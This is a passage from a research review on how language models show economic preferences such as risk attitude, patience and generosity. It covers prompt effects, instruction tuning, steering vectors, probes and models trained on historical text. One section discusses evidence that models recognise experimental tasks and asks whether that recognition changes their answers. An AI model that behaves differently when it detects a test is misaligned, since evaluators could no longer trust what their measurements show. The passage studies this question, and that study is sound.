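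No attitude to risk can explain choosing a gamble that pays at most 25 over a sure 50, because the gamble is worse however the coin lands. Fan and colleagues treat this choice as extreme risk-seeking, but the model was following the word "risky" as an instruction. Researchers can check for this in a wealth experiment by including a few gambles that nobody should take. If the model takes them when playing the "rich" character, the prompt has probably worked as an instruction.

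### Before and after instruction training

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested six small models that had been trained in different ways. The models took a 13-question risk-tolerance test from personal finance, with prompts that were neutral, aggressive or cautious in tone. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs of lotteries, and the researchers looked for the utility formula that best predicted their choices on new pairs, where random guessing would get half right.

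| Model | Training | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text only | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Text only | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Mathematics | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |
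| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Answers from a reasoning model | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |

The neutral scores are similar, and all six fall in the test's average range. The scale runs from 13 to 47, so random answers would also score near the middle. Instruction tuning lowered both models' neutral scores slightly but had a much larger effect on how far they followed the prompt's tone. The gap between the aggressive and cautious scores grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen.

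A wealth effect that appears only after instruction tuning may come from a stronger tendency to follow hints. An effect already present in the base model can't come from post-training, but it could still be role-play, which base models can also do.

Wang, Li and Chen also conclude that preference-trained models, which are trained on ratings of answers, fit the formulas poorly. Their evidence seems to be the last two models in the table, but neither is a preference-trained version of another model there. Meta and Alibaba had also used preference training on the two instruction-tuned models, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Ouyang and colleagues come closer to isolating it with their ethics training, which made models more cautious.

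### How steering works

Researchers can also change an open model's choice by changing its internal computations rather than the prompt, as Cook and colleagues did in the dictator game. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, and the next layer works on those numbers.

To steer a model toward impatience, a researcher starts with pairs of texts that differ only in that respect. An example in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers $10 now or $100 after a week. One copy of the text ends with the letter for the $10, and the other with the letter for the $100. The researcher runs both copies through the model, records the numbers at one layer, and subtracts one list from the other. The average difference over many such samples, 250 in that study, is the steering vector v. The researcher then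 asks a new question and, at the same layer, replaces the model's list h with

h′ = h + c × v,

where c sets the strength of the push. The remaining layers continue from h′. A positive c should make the model more likely to take early money, and a negative c less likely.

Because the prompt stays the same, any change in the answer comes from the vector added to the model's activations. Any disturbance might have the same effect, so researchers also test a random vector of equal strength. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, adding a preference vector on the words of one task and subtracting it on those of another controlled which task the model picked, while a random vector had no effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector strongly enough on one task fully determined the choice, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to pick that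 task.

### Risk, patience and sharing inside models

Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, used prompts that called for risk-averse or risk-seeking answers to find a single direction that ordered several models' lottery choices. Pushing the models toward risk-seeking also lowered their discount rates, making them more patient, and pushing them toward risk aversion had the opposite effect. The models' gifts in the dictator game changed only weakly, and differently from model to model. In a January 2026 summary for the seminar series Metrics and Models, Leng describes the direction as part of the mechanism by which models decide.

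If a prompt about wealth pushes a model along this direction, the model will look both bolder and more patient. A researcher who counts these as separate findings will overstate the evidence, because both come from the same shift. A large change in sharing would need another cause.

The link between risk aversion and impatience may exist because a payment next month might never arrive, which gives a cautious chooser reason to prefer money now. Repeating the test with guaranteed payments would show whether the link persists. Leng and Nguyen call this link the reverse of the human pattern, in which risk-averse people tend to be more patient. The human evidence looks less settled, because richer people in the international surveys were both more patient and more willing to take risks. The two traits could still be opposed among people with the same income.

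Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for patience inside Qwen3-4B. One of their methods, activation patching, copies the values computed in one part of the model on one prompt into its run on another, then checks whether the choice changes. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the second half of the model. Steering at layer 22 then multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. In open-ended writing, steering toward the short term produced advice about urgent problems, while steering toward the long term produced strategy. The best result came at a strength of 50, but text quality fell at 60, so the usable range was narrow.

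A model's sharing depends partly on specific internal features. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. They compared the "generous" and "selfish" prompts and kept the 2,048 features that differed most reliably. They then took the 328 of these that were most active in multi-step reasoning and gave them their selfish values during the generous run. This cut gifts by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing the same number of other features cut gifts by 0.6 points.

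They then built a steering vector from the dictator game and applied it to other games. In a trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way and hopes the other player will return some. The model invested an average of 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity, and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. Steering barely changed its answers to three number puzzles, so the vector did not simply make the model give larger numbers.

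This is some of the best evidence that a model's choices in different games have a common source, but the source may not be generosity. Some of the features make words such as "split", "half" and "middle" more likely, so the vector could favour middling amounts whenever a question has no correct answer. The puzzles can't rule this out because they have correct answers, but dictator games in which each dollar given becomes $4 or 25 cents can. With $100 to divide, a giver who wants equal payoffs should give $20 in the first game and $80 in the second, whereas one drawn to the middle would give about $50 in both. Zhang and colleagues ran both games and found that the generous push raised gifts, but a rise alone doesn't show whether the model was moving toward equal payoffs or toward the middle.

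### Why a direction does not prove a stable preference

A layer of Llama 3.3 70B holds 8,192 numbers per token. With that many numbers and a few hundred examples, a researcher can almost always find a direction that separates two groups, even if the labels are random. The direction therefore has to separate the groups in new examples too. Fan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a trait from the numbers in a layer, and it classified 82% of new trials correctly.

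Even so, the probe may not have detected an attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues created the training examples by varying the prize and labelling each trial by whether the model gambled. Because the model gambles when the prize is large, the probe could score well by detecting the size of the prize. Adding the probe's direction would then make the gamble look more valuable without making the model more tolerant of risk.

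A direction's name also depends on the researcher's theory. Fan and colleagues counted accepting an ultimatum offer as altruism, although a purely selfish player accepts every offer. Zhang and colleagues' push toward generosity instead made responders demand more before accepting, so two directions with nearly the same name can push the same choice in opposite ways.

If a model had one fixed attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should lead to similar directions in the model's activations. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compared two measures on Gemma 2 9B. In the first, the model made 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles. The gamble it chose each time was kept and paired with a new random one, and the gambles kept most often were taken as the ones it preferred. In the second, the model stated the most it would pay for each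 gamble. The researchers then found the directions that best matched each set of results. The two directions had a correlation of −0.63 in an early layer, about zero in layer 10, and 0.64 in the last layer, where they agreed most.

Both directions changed the model's choices between gambles and sure sums, while a third, built from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect. Choices responded most in layers 39 to 41, near the output, while ratings of the risk in activities such as bungee jumping responded most in earlier layers. Zhu and colleagues compare this to people perceiving before they decide. The direction for seeing danger may therefore differ from the direction for accepting it, so a poor character could avoid a gamble either because it sees more danger or because it accepts less.

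A preference can also be easiest to read at one layer and easiest to change at another. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' probe read patience best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, but steering was weak there and worked best several layers earlier. Their model provides the most direct evidence that finding a direction for a preference does not establish a disposition. Its representation of patience could be read and steered, yet once the prompt set a deadline, its choices mostly followed the position of the options.

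Steering can help compare the choices a model makes as itself with those it makes in role-play. A researcher could record the model's internal activity when the model itself is rich and when it is poor, then do the same for a character it plays. If the rich-poor differences in activity point in the same direction, and steering with each one changes choices in the other setting, the model uses a shared mechanism for both. That mechanism could still be either a disposition or a habit of imitation.

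### Signs that a model recognises the test

Fan and colleagues' features give some evidence of how a model interprets these games. During the lottery, one of the three most active features for most agents was about "experimental procedures". During the ultimatum game, the top three included one about game theory, and a lower-ranked feature was about participants' tasks in research studies. Another language model generated these descriptions, so they are approximate.

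Other models have expressed similar recognition, including some in the job-search, discounting and overwork studies. Recognition therefore seems common in textbook tasks, but this is weaker evidence that recognition changes a model's answers. A feature about experiments may be active only because the prompt reads like an experiment. Researchers could test whether recognition affects the answers by weakening the feature and checking whether the effect of wealth changes. They could also place the choice within ordinary work, such as a long set of household accounts in which one decision is a gamble.

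### Models trained on old text

If an era's writing reflects its values, a model trained only on that writing should choose differently from a modern one. Prompting a modern model to play characters from the past is a poor substitute. Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and ChatGPT* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played 148 literary characters in the dictator game. Seventeenth-century characters made selfish choices 41% of the time, compared with 21% for twenty-first-century characters. The trend resembles Hanson's return to sharing, but all 888 decisions came from one modern model's idea of those characters. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that such models may apply present-day norms to the past however carefully researchers prompt them.

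Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text. The largest model here is talkie, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model about half that size on text from before 1913 and limited its instruction training to words found in the historical sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish before 1918 and describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

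Researchers do not seem to have given any of these models the standard economic tasks. The models would have a major advantage, because a model trained only on text up to 1930 can't recall the results of the dictator and ultimatum games, which economists devised in the 1980s.

English text from the early twentieth century comes from an industrial society, however, so it can't represent Morris's farmers. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of classical Chinese trained on pre-modern works, comes closer to a farming society. No such model can represent foragers, who left almost no writing of their own. Ranke-4B could instead be used to study the effect of hard times. If they affect what people write, a version whose training text ends after the Great Depression might be more cautious than one whose text ends in 1913, much as Americans who lived through poor stock returns took fewer risks. The two world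 wars would complicate the comparison.

Elites also wrote most of the surviving text, according to a paper cited in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. A model trained on such text might praise hard work and obedience because landlords wanted those qualities in their tenants. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth hope that historical models will extend measurements of attitudes back in time, but they report similar concerns about which archives survived. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) state in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to a historical model does not establish what people of the period believed.

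A fair comparison also needs a modern model of equal ability. Talkie's developers trained a twin with the same design and computing budget on text from the modern web. *Introducing talkie* reports that the old-text model performs worse on average, and that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge. The twins differ in the type of text as well as its era, since talkie was trained on books, newspapers and patents and the modern model on web pages. The developers trained the chat version of talkie on etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but then used another language model to judge its answers. If that judge was trained on modern text, talkie may have picked up modern manners from its judgments.

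The text-only version avoids the judge, but it can only continue a passage. A researcher could write a letter in which a farmer weighs a sure price for the harvest against a gamble on next month's market, then compare the probabilities of the two endings. Changing the farmer's savings would test whether wealth affects the choice, and giving both twins the same letter would show whether old text makes that effect larger.

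### Imitation or a real link

Suppose these tests show that a model takes fewer risks when poor because it learned from human writing that poor people do. The link is still real for anyone who puts the model in charge of a budget, because it helps them predict that the model will become cautious as its money runs out. People also learn many of their values from others, and nobody calls a farmer's thrift unreal because his parents taught it to him. Zhang and colleagues' finding of transfer between games gives this view some support, since it suggests that what a model learns can shape its choices in more than one setting.

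On the opposing view, the model only imitates, and its developer can replace the imitation at will. Wang, Li and Chen used pairs of better and worse answers to train the six models in their table to follow chosen utility formulas. On new lotteries, the instruction-tuned Llama then made the same choices as a chooser with logarithmic utility 92% of the time, close to the 94% that the formula itself achieves when choices include some randomness. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk. If a short course of training can make a cautious model risk-seeking, a link between poverty and caution may not hold in the next release.

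A real disposition can still change, so easy retraining does not show that a model lacked one. How widely the retraining changes the model's answers is more informative. When Wang, Li and Chen trained models to seek risk in lotteries, the models' answers about financial risks changed clearly, but their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less. The new attitude was therefore mostly limited to money.

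The same method could test a link with wealth by training a model to ignore its balance in lotteries, then checking whether poverty still affected its choices about insurance, job offers and sharing. If the effect disappeared in those choices too, a common disposition would be the better explanation, but if it disappeared only in lotteries, the model had probably learned a separate habit for each kind of question.
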